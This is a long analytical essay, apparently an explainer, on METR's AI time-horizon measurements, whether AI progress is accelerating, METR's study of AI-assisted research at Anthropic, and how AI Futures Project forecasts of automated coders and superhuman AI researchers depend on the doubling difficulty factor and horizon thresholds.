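| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 60 to 320 minutes | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 5 to 12 hours | 2 months |

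Horizons hardly grew for more than a year, then grew very fast, then somewhat more slowly, then faster again. If each doubling had taken less time than the last, the doubling times would fall from row to row. The average doubling time also depends on the starting point. It is 3.8 months from the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.5, but about three months when starting six months later, with GPT-4o.

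The choice of tasks also affects the measured doubling time. For models since 2023, the switch to Time Horizon 1.1 shortened it by a fifth, mainly because older models' estimated horizons fell and recent models' rose. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time about as much as two successive doublings would under the 10% rule.

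The January figures also predate METR's March correction, which cut recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut at the end of the series removes about a third of a doubling. There were about six and a half doublings between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the cut would lengthen the average doubling time by only about 5%.

### Whether the shape of the curve is visible

Exponential and superexponential curves can look almost the same for years. If the best horizon rises exponentially from 5 to 320 minutes in 30 months, it doubles six times, once every five months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the same rise starts with a doubling of 6.4 months and ends with one of 3.8. The two curves are furthest apart around month 17, when the exponential one is at 50 minutes and the other is at 36.

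This difference is small compared with METR's measurement error. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so the upper end is more than four times the lower. But after month 30, the two curves separate quickly. With exponential growth, the horizon takes another 30 months to reach 341 hours. Under the 10% rule, it takes 16 months, and the horizon becomes infinite at month 64.

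Jonas Moss similarly argued in a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories. He also argued that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Results from more models would help, but less than one might expect, because every model attempts the same tasks. If METR is wrong about how long one of those tasks takes humans, the error affects every model's estimate and doesn't average out.

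The latest models provide the most information about whether growth is speeding up, but their horizons are the least certain. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean almost no improvement on Claude Opus 4.5 in two and a half months, while the high end would mean a doubling every three weeks. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

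Estimates of the doubling time held steady in ErnestScribbler's November 2026 robustness check, even though an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But these tests concern the average doubling time and don't establish whether it is shrinking, which is much harder to measure.

An error that affects only long tasks can make a straight trend look curved. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Suppose these estimates were too long and Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 160 minutes instead of the measured 320. The average doubling time since November 2023 would rise from 3.8 months to 4.5, but the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would rise more, from 3.7 months to 6.4. Growth would then appear to have slowed instead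 of staying fast and steady.

When Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, the best models were less than half a doubling below METR's 16-hour limit for reliable estimates. METR's series on these tasks ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos.

The 20 November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models and uses much longer tasks. Its title says that capabilities relevant to AI research are "improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR found that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially. That is evidence against an early end to exponential growth, but weaker evidence against gradual acceleration, since a gently accelerating curve would also look exponential over a few doublings. The switch to new tasks could also change the estimated doubling time, as happened in January, even if AI progress continued at the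 same rate.

Newsroom America also describes METR's original chart as showing a doubling every four months, but METR's first paper gave seven months. Comparing the November results with four months instead of seven would show much less acceleration.

### Whether longer doublings are easier

A direct way to test whether doublings get easier is to ignore release dates and measure how much harder tasks become for AI as they get longer. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, did this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks.

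They gave each AI an ability, a, and each task a difficulty, θ, and estimated both from the pattern of successes and failures. In their model, the logarithm of an AI's odds of success on a task is

a − βθ

where β is the same for every AI. METR's standard method in effect assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Holmes and Schmitt describe METR's curve as a convenient form, not a statement about how an AI's reasoning degrades on harder problems. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that could rise at different rates at different lengths but could never fall.

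Difficulty rose at a fairly constant rate, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and the flexible curve did better on average in all 12. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the flexible curve made almost no difference for the strongest AIs.

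What this implies for the doubling difficulty factor, d, depends on how AI ability grows with effective compute. The effective compute needed to double the horizon, measured in doublings, is

(extra difficulty of the longer tasks) / (ability gained from each doubling of effective compute)

Nguyen and Fithian measured only the numerator of this fraction. If the denominator is constant, d is the difficulty added by one horizon doubling divided by the difficulty added by the previous one. The table uses invented numbers in which each doubling on the flat stretch adds a quarter as much difficulty as a doubling elsewhere.

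| Horizon doubling | Extra difficulty | d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 minutes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 to 8, 8 to 16 and 16 to 32 minutes | 0.25 each | 1 |
| 32 to 64 minutes | 1 | 4 |
| Each later doubling | 1 | 1 |

If an AI improved at a steady rate, its time horizon would go from 2 to 32 minutes in the time that a single doubling takes outside that range. Growth would then return to its old speed, but someone who saw only the rise from 2 to 32 minutes might think horizons had started to accelerate towards infinity.

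On this evidence, d is close to 1 for tasks between about half an hour and a day, if each doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of ability. The location of the flat stretch also fits poorly with Kokotajlo's theory that there are fewer new skills to learn as tasks get longer, because in METR's data the easiest doublings are at the short end and the later ones don't get steadily easier.

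The data can't refute his claim about tasks that take weeks or years, because METR's longest task takes 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian think difficulty could rise unusually slowly or unusually steeply beyond the current range. Even within the range, 29% of the human times, including most of those for long tasks, are expert estimates rather than measurements. If the experts gave longer times to tasks that looked harder, they could have made the relationship between task length and difficulty look straighter than it is.

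The flat stretch does not explain why METR's horizons rose so fast between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though they crossed most of it in that period. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their ability estimates over time without converting them to minutes, and after rescaling, these were almost identical to METR's logarithmic horizons. Because METR assumes a straight line, its horizons behave like ability scores converted to minutes at a fixed rate. Their rapid rise therefore reflects a rapid rise in ability, which would need an explanation even if task length had never been measured.

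### One growth rate, two unknowns

Horizons can grow faster because effective compute grows faster or because each horizon doubling takes fewer doublings of effective compute, and METR's chart shows only the combined effect. For example, if the doubling time falls from 196 to 89 days over six horizon doublings, and each horizon doubling initially takes two doublings of effective compute, the three explanations in the next table fit equally well.

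| Explanation | Doubling time of effective compute at the end | Doublings of effective compute needed per horizon doubling at the end | Implied d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs grow faster | 44 days, down from 98 | 2 | 1 |
| Doublings get easier | 98 days | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| Both, in equal proportion | 66 days | 1.35 | 0.94 |

The second explanation implies roughly the 10% rule. With the first, the same chart provides no evidence for that rule at all. (METR's 196 days is an average that includes the recent fast period, so the real change could be larger.)

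Reinforcement learning is a plausible reason for the faster growth since 2024. In December 2024, during the fastest stretch in the earlier table, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Reinforcement learning also suits tasks that a program can grade, like METR's.

A developer can temporarily increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than its total budget. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of training compute multiplies that spending by 50, or 5.6 doublings, on top of any growth in the budget. After that, the share can only double once more. *METR Time Horizons* therefore expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of spending on compute.

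On this account, growth would speed up and then return to roughly its former rate, without any change in how hard long tasks are. Someone fitting a curve during the speed-up could mistake it for the start of a finite-time blow-up.

Slower growth in compute would have the opposite effect. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months, and training compute and better algorithms each contribute half of the growth in effective compute. If training compute then grows half as fast while algorithms keep improving at the same rate, total growth falls by a quarter and the doubling time rises to 5.3 months. But researchers also need compute to test new algorithms, so algorithmic progress could slow too. If it also slows by half, the doubling time rises to eight months.

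If growth in effective compute halved, easier doublings could eventually compensate. With d = 0.9, this would take between six and seven horizon doublings. The measured doubling time would at first lengthen, then return to its old value.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

In its study of Anthropic, METR tried to identify causes using data that outsiders normally can't see. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. Zvi says METR could examine evidence including the scores of unreleased models, the compute used in different kinds of training, records of algorithmic improvements, and about 15 interviews with staff.

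METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than a time horizon. Since October 2025, the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the index, a horizon that had been doubling every 89 days would now double every 47.

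The result depends partly on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them in July, August–September and September–October. Without the newest models, the estimate had been about 1.7. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. This may be why the November horizon update, which covers public models, found exponential growth in the same month.

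METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. In the podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez said that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If that 80% is a share of the extra growth, then without AI's help progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

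If this is right, growth in inputs accounts for most of the acceleration. Ruling out training compute as the cause also means that algorithms must have improved much faster than before. If compute and algorithms had contributed equally to growth in the index, and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress would have to become 2.8 times as fast for the index to grow 1.9 times as fast. If each doubling of effective compute also produced 20% more progress than before, algorithmic progress would only have to become 2.2 times as fast. The index alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

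METR used other evidence to reach its 80% figure, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning, saying its redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. So even someone with the full report might arrive at a rather different share.

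The public evidence is more limited. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. A few months earlier, they had reported half that for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae says METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Staff told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

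METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that its growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal growth afterwards look like an acceleration. In METR's horizon measurements, however, growth was unusually fast for most of that period. The two series cover different companies and combine different tests, so they needn't agree, but neither clearly shows what normal growth is.

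Faster AI-assisted research at Anthropic can't explain much of the earlier rise in time horizons, because their growth had already sped up during METR's comparison period at Anthropic, from March 2024 to October 2025. Reinforcement learning is a better candidate for that rise, and AI-assisted research for the rise that METR found after October 2025. Two separate causes, one after the other, could produce what looks like a single smoothly accelerating curve.

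AI labour is becoming a larger input to research at OpenAI too. OpenAI calculates that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents per day in October 2026 at list prices, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, usage was $23,000 a day and had more than doubled in a month. But usage measures how much work researchers give to agents, not how much progress results, and some of it may go on failed attempts.

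In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes slower growth on OpenAI's real work. This is compatible with METR's finding of faster progress on well-specified tasks. If Naam is right about the difference, METR's study shows acceleration in the abilities that companies can most easily train, and they might need AI-assisted research just to keep real-work horizons growing at their old speed.

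METR saw no evidence of major limits on algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study. Without such limits, AI-assisted research could keep speeding up the growth of effective compute.

### Data that could separate the causes

The cleanest test would be to train models with very different amounts of compute but the same methods, then measure their horizons at the same time. Neither release dates nor improvements in algorithms could then explain the differences in horizon. The table shows what would happen if the smallest model had a one-hour horizon and the first doubling of the horizon took four times as much compute.

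| Training compute, relative to the smallest model | Horizon if d = 1 | Horizon if d = 0.9 | Horizon if d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 16 | 4 hours | 4.3 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 64 | 8 hours | 10 hours | 17 hours |
| 256 | 16 hours | 29 hours | 148 hours |

The models would have to cover a wide range of compute. With 16 times as much compute, the three predictions are within 25% of each other, a difference much smaller than METR's error bars. Even with 256 times as much, METR might struggle to distinguish a time horizon of 16 hours from one of 29 hours, though it should be able to rule out 148 hours. Comparing the small and large models that companies already sell would be cheaper but less reliable, because companies often train them by different methods.

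Measuring how long people take on longer tasks would test Kokotajlo's claim more directly. Researchers could extend the curve of difficulty against task length and check whether it flattens between a day and a month. Having three people attempt each of 100 month-long tasks would take about 50,000 hours, or 25 working years, which is 20 times as much human work as METR's original study required. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for its expenditure horizon, this would cost about $7.5 million, which a large AI company could afford. Collecting the results would also take at least a month, during which the models would keep improving.

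Researchers could also compare horizons with an ability score that doesn't depend on task length. If ability grew steadily while horizons accelerated, longer tasks would be getting easier relative to shorter ones. If both accelerated, the cause would have to be faster growth in inputs or more ability from each doubling of effective compute. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores and METR's horizons have moved together so far, which is evidence against the first possibility at the task lengths METR has tested. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with tasks that take weeks.

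Records of training inputs could distinguish between the remaining two possibilities. For each model, an analyst would need its training compute, the share used for reinforcement learning, and an estimate of how much less compute the latest algorithms need for the same result. The analyst could then calculate how much effective compute each horizon doubling took, and whether that amount was falling. METR had access to much of this information at Anthropic, but the company treats it as confidential.

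If compute growth slowed, outsiders could test whether horizon doublings are getting easier without anyone's cooperation, as long as they could still estimate how much compute companies were using. If effective compute grew half as fast and horizon doubling times doubled and stayed there, d would be about 1. If doubling times then shortened while effective compute kept growing slowly, doublings would be getting easier.

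## How much forecasts depend on the assumption

Nobody has measured the doubling difficulty factor, d, at task lengths of months or years, so forecasters must choose it by judgement. The AI Futures Project has published its models and many of their parameters since April 2025. These models show how much forecast dates depend on d, the milestone threshold and how much AI speeds up research.

### The April 2025 model

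When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario's timelines model, by Lifland and Jurkovic, forecast when the leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

One of the model's two methods extended METR's 80% time horizons. It gave 45% weight each to superexponential and exponential growth, and 10% to subexponential growth. The superexponential case followed the 10% rule. The horizon started at 15 minutes, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months and an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months.

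Of the two forecasters, Jurkovic thought a horizon of 1.5 months would be enough for a superhuman coder, while Lifland required 10 years. The table shows how many months it would take to reach each threshold under the central estimates, before the model adjusts for faster research and for the time needed to make the coder cheap.

| Threshold | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
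|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (250 hours) | 44.8 | 29.3 |
| 10 working years (20,000 hours) | 73.3 | 36.9 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. Using the higher threshold delays the forecast date by more than two years if doubling times are constant, but by less than eight months if they shrink. Assuming shrinking rather than constant doubling times brings the date forward by about 16 months at Jurkovic's threshold and by three years at Lifland's.

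### titotal's critique and the reply

titotal objected most to the superexponential curve. The model treated the 10% reduction as certain, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the forecast. The curve also made the date nearly independent of how capable AI was at the start.

A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds almost 36 doublings. These would take over 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each, but under the 10% rule they delay the 10-year threshold by only eight months. In the user's simulation, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The peak probably came from the superexponential runs, and the median moved because more than half of the weight was on slower curves.

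titotal also questioned the evidence for the curve. One argument in the original write-up was that companies now release models sooner after training them, so the true trend was bending upwards more than the public one. titotal pointed out that this works the other way. If the older models had existed for months before their release, progress between them and the newer ones took longer than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

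The AI Futures Project accepted several corrections in its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* and paid titotal $500. The largest error was in the code that calculated how much AI would speed up research. Fixing it made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. That fix and others, many of them prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median with Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

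Errors that titotal found account for nine months of the delay, but the critique did not persuade the group to reduce the weight on superexponential growth, the assumption it attacked most strongly. They said they should have given it more than 45%, because an AI much more capable than people would have an infinite horizon and because longer tasks depend more on general planning skills.

After the bug fix, the superexponential curve also matched past horizons better, and the exponential curve matched them worse. The AI Futures Project attributes the better match to luck, because they hadn't tested the curve against past data before publishing it. They also warn against relying on one noisy trend, which METR assembled from three sets of tasks with different properties.

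titotal and the group disagree about what such a model is good for. titotal advises people to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty instead of relying on a model with so little support. Lifland replies that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to make some assumption about when AGI will arrive, and that refusing to give a number often amounts to assuming it is far away. He has a point, but it supports publishing a range of forecasts more than it supports any particular curve. Lifland himself had put his median at 2030, later than his model's output, to allow for mistakes he hadn't found.

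### How the AI Futures Model uses d

The December 2025 model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, replaced the choice between three types of curve with the doubling difficulty factor. It first calculates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. If the required horizon is n doublings away and the next one takes k doublings of effective compute, the requirement is

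k(1 − d^n)/(1 − d)

doublings of effective compute, or kn if d is 1. A separate part of the model forecasts effective compute from training compute, human researchers, computing power for experiments and the help that AI gives to research. The Automated Coder arrives when the forecast reaches the requirement.

After that, the model tracks research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The next milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all human researchers at the company unnecessary. Superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, comes later.

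Changing d from 0.92 to 1 moves the model's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. One reader ran the model with d = 1 and got a date of 2042 for an Automated Coder. Kwa gives a range of 2028 to 2050.

These differences are much larger than the curve alone would produce. Suppose an agent has an 80% horizon of one hour, the threshold is three working years (6,000 hours), and the first doubling takes five and a half months. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the agent reaches the threshold after 45 months with d = 0.92 and after 69 months with d = 1. The difference is two years, compared with more than ten in the forecasts above.

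But in the model, growth in computing power and in the number of researchers slows. If growth in effective compute halved after 40 months, the two dates would be 49 and 98 months. The agent with d = 0.92 would have almost finished its doublings when the slowdown came, while the other would have more than two fifths left.

When the model uses time horizons to set how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires, a higher requirement also means that agents can take over less of the coding at any given level of effective compute. Research then speeds up later, which delays the Automated Coder further. A small change in d can therefore change the date a lot, even if d has no direct effect on how well AI does research.

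The probability ranges only partly reflect this uncertainty. With Lifland's parameters, the model's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2030. He moved his own median to mid-2032 because of possible errors and because suitable training data might be scarce. He gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one arriving only after 2085.

### When the threshold stops mattering

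In April 2026, Kokotajlo reduced the 80% horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. This removes log₂(3), or 1.58, doublings. At a constant four months per doubling, his forecast date becomes 6.3 months earlier.

Suppose that an agent starts with a 16-hour 80% horizon, its first doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After seven doublings its horizon is 2,048 hours, about one working year, and the next doubling takes 1.9 months. The horizon then grows from one year to three in 2.9 months. Kokotajlo's change would therefore shift the forecast by less than half as much as it would with constant doubling times.

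To compare this with the effect of d, let T be the time for the first doubling and n the number of doublings to the lower threshold. With d below 1, tripling the threshold costs

T × d^n × (1 − d^1.58)/(1 − d)

and, if effective compute grows at a constant rate, using d = 1 instead delays the lower threshold by

T × (n − (1 − d^n)/(1 − d))

The first expression shrinks as the threshold gets further away, and the second grows. The next table gives both in months for T = 4 and d = 0.9.

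| Lower threshold | Doublings away | Delay from tripling it, d = 1 | Delay from tripling it, d = 0.9 | Delay from using d = 1 instead of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 hours | 2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 512 hours | 5 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2,048 hours | 7 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| 16,384 hours | 10 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 13.9 |

For a threshold of 64 hours, the choice of threshold affects the forecast most, and d matters very little. For a threshold of about three working months, the two matter equally if d is 0.9. For thresholds of one working year or more, d matters more, even if the forecaster assumes constant doubling times when measuring the effect of the threshold.

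The result also depends on how uncertain the forecaster is about each number. Changing d from 0.9 to 0.95 moves the one-year date by only 3.3 months, about as much as tripling the threshold. But Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about the threshold by a factor of 80. With constant doubling times, this disagreement had a larger effect than the choice of curve did at Jurkovic's threshold.

Only a forecaster who is already confident that d is well below 1 can assume that any long threshold gives about the same date. A forecaster who thinks d might be 1 can't ignore the threshold, because in that case each tripling of it still adds more than six months. If no finite horizon is enough for an Automated Coder, the forecast depends entirely on d, which determines whether and when the horizon becomes infinite.

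The threshold also depends on what counts as completing a task. The AI Futures Project requires the AI to work at least as fast as the median person at the company who does similar tasks, and to use no more than its proportional share of the computing power. METR's definition has neither requirement. An agent that completes year-long tasks only by using enormous amounts of computing power could therefore meet Kokotajlo's one-year threshold under METR's definition but not under the AI Futures Project's.

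### What moved the dates in 2026

The table gives the median dates of the two forecasters who have taken part throughout. The last row is for a more demanding milestone than the others.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
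| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably in 2027 | probably in 2027 |

The December dates in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original AI 2027 model did. The group attributes most of this delay to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, which it says changed its views more than new data did. It does not attribute any of the delay to a higher d or a higher threshold.

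In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both forecasts about a year and a half earlier. It added new models and METR's newer set of tasks. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also changed his threshold because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The update lists no change in d.

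It doesn't divide the change among these causes, but a rough calculation is possible. If the first doubling takes 4 months instead of 5.5, the agent with a one-hour horizon reaches the three-year threshold 18.8 months sooner if d is 1, and 12.2 months sooner if d is 0.92. Lowering the threshold to one year brings the date forward by another 6.3 or 2.5 months, respectively. The lower threshold accounts for between a sixth and a quarter of the combined change, or about three to five months of Kokotajlo's 18.

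Lifland's forecast moved about as far as Kokotajlo's, although the update reports no change in Lifland's threshold. This supports the conclusion that most of the April revision came from believing that horizons were currently growing faster, which is different from believing that each doubling is easier than the last.

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) stopped relying mainly on time horizons. Their reasons were that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that disagreements about superexponential growth can lead to vastly different dates. They still use time horizons, along with AI company revenue, but give the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers.

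The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift for an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an Automated Coder is May 2028. If the threshold were 32, as in the full model, the date would be only three and a half months later.

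The method depends much less on the growth curve because the milestone is only a few doublings away. But it depends heavily on the starting value, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With his other estimates unchanged, starting at 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030, and starting at 4 gives September 2027. METR thought its figure was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The Anthropic staff's estimates were probably too high.

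A reader also objected that a large uplift doesn't show that AI can work without people. If programmers become 20 times as productive but still have to make one essential decision each day, a company can't produce anything without them. The AI Futures Project's full model handles this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, but the uplift trend can't show when people will no longer be needed.

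The horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three methods use the same forecast of effective compute and he chose the parameters for each. The group acknowledges that they could have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters.

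Kokotajlo used the AI 2027 scenario as a further check. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to 75%. The scenario begins in April 2025 and has coding automated 1.75 years later, by the start of 2027. At 75% of that pace, automating coding would take 2.33 years, until mid-2027. This calculation needs no value for d, but it assumes that progress will follow the scenario's accelerating path at a constant fraction of its speed.

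Kokotajlo's median moved about seven months earlier between April and August, and Lifland's about six. The group didn't publish how much of this came from each cause. It clarified that its dates now assume progress as fast as technically possible, without deliberate slowdowns. Its forecasters had previously been inconsistent about this assumption, so a small part of the change could come from the clarification.

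The two forecasters used the same data and model but still disagreed about the parameters, and their forecasts still differed by more than two years. When a reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* asked why they hadn't converged as the dates approached, Lifland called the situation "somewhat concerning".

### The November forecasts

In November, METR's study of Anthropic changed the forecasts more than any new horizon measurement had. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's estimates that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. This is a much bigger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power for experiments.

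The forecasters hadn't expected such a large speed-up. Even under Kokotajlo's August parameters, the most aggressive in the group, it had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. He had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all the forecasters think one will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance that an AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

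They reached these dates by several methods.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
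| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

Kokotajlo's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved forward by at least a year, mostly because of evidence about research speed-up. The group names METR's report as the largest influence and reports no change to d or the horizon threshold. The first five methods don't extrapolate time horizons. Proving that d is exactly 1 would therefore no longer refute the forecast, although Davidson's result assumes that feedback through software alone is strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

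The last method keeps the old model and discards every run that doesn't match METR's estimate. The filter could favour runs with a low d or a low threshold, since these also bring automation forward. Relying on runs that were very unlikely under the model is also risky. The failure to predict the speed-up could mean that the true parameters lie at the edge of their range, or that the model itself is wrong. The group proposed several explanations but couldn't reach a strong conclusion.

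The result also depends on when the speed-up began. If the group also requires a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date falls after February 2027. Runs that match only the November figure usually have faster growth in AI's contribution than runs that match both.

The methods use different calculations, but several rely on METR's report or on information from Anthropic, so they could share the same errors. Anthropic's redactions would make such errors hard to find. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even Cotra, who works at METR and takes the danger very seriously, thinks the debate urgently needs far more and better evidence.

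Naam cites data from OpenAI and Google that suggest much slower progress on real work. He uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released comparable detail. His evidence is therefore a stronger objection to forecasts based on METR's horizons than to the claim that research at Anthropic has sped up.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report. Many of the revised forecasts look to him like belated corrections by people who should have believed AI companies' accounts of their own progress sooner. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose uplift estimates Kokotajlo had partly relied on, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3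 times in 2026.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts much of METR's finding but disputes two steps in the forecast. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of the acceleration, but he thinks greater use of compute for experiments probably contributed. If experiments explain much of the acceleration, AI accounts for less of it than METR's estimate of about 80%, and improving the AI would speed up research by less than the forecast assumes.

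He also objects to the step from an AI that automates AI research to one that outperforms experts in nearly every field. The AI Futures Model treats the second as a further milestone of AI research. Many people who expect slower progress think it depends on collecting data in fields outside AI, which could take a long time however good the AI is at research. METR's study contains no evidence about that step, so it gives them no reason to change their minds.
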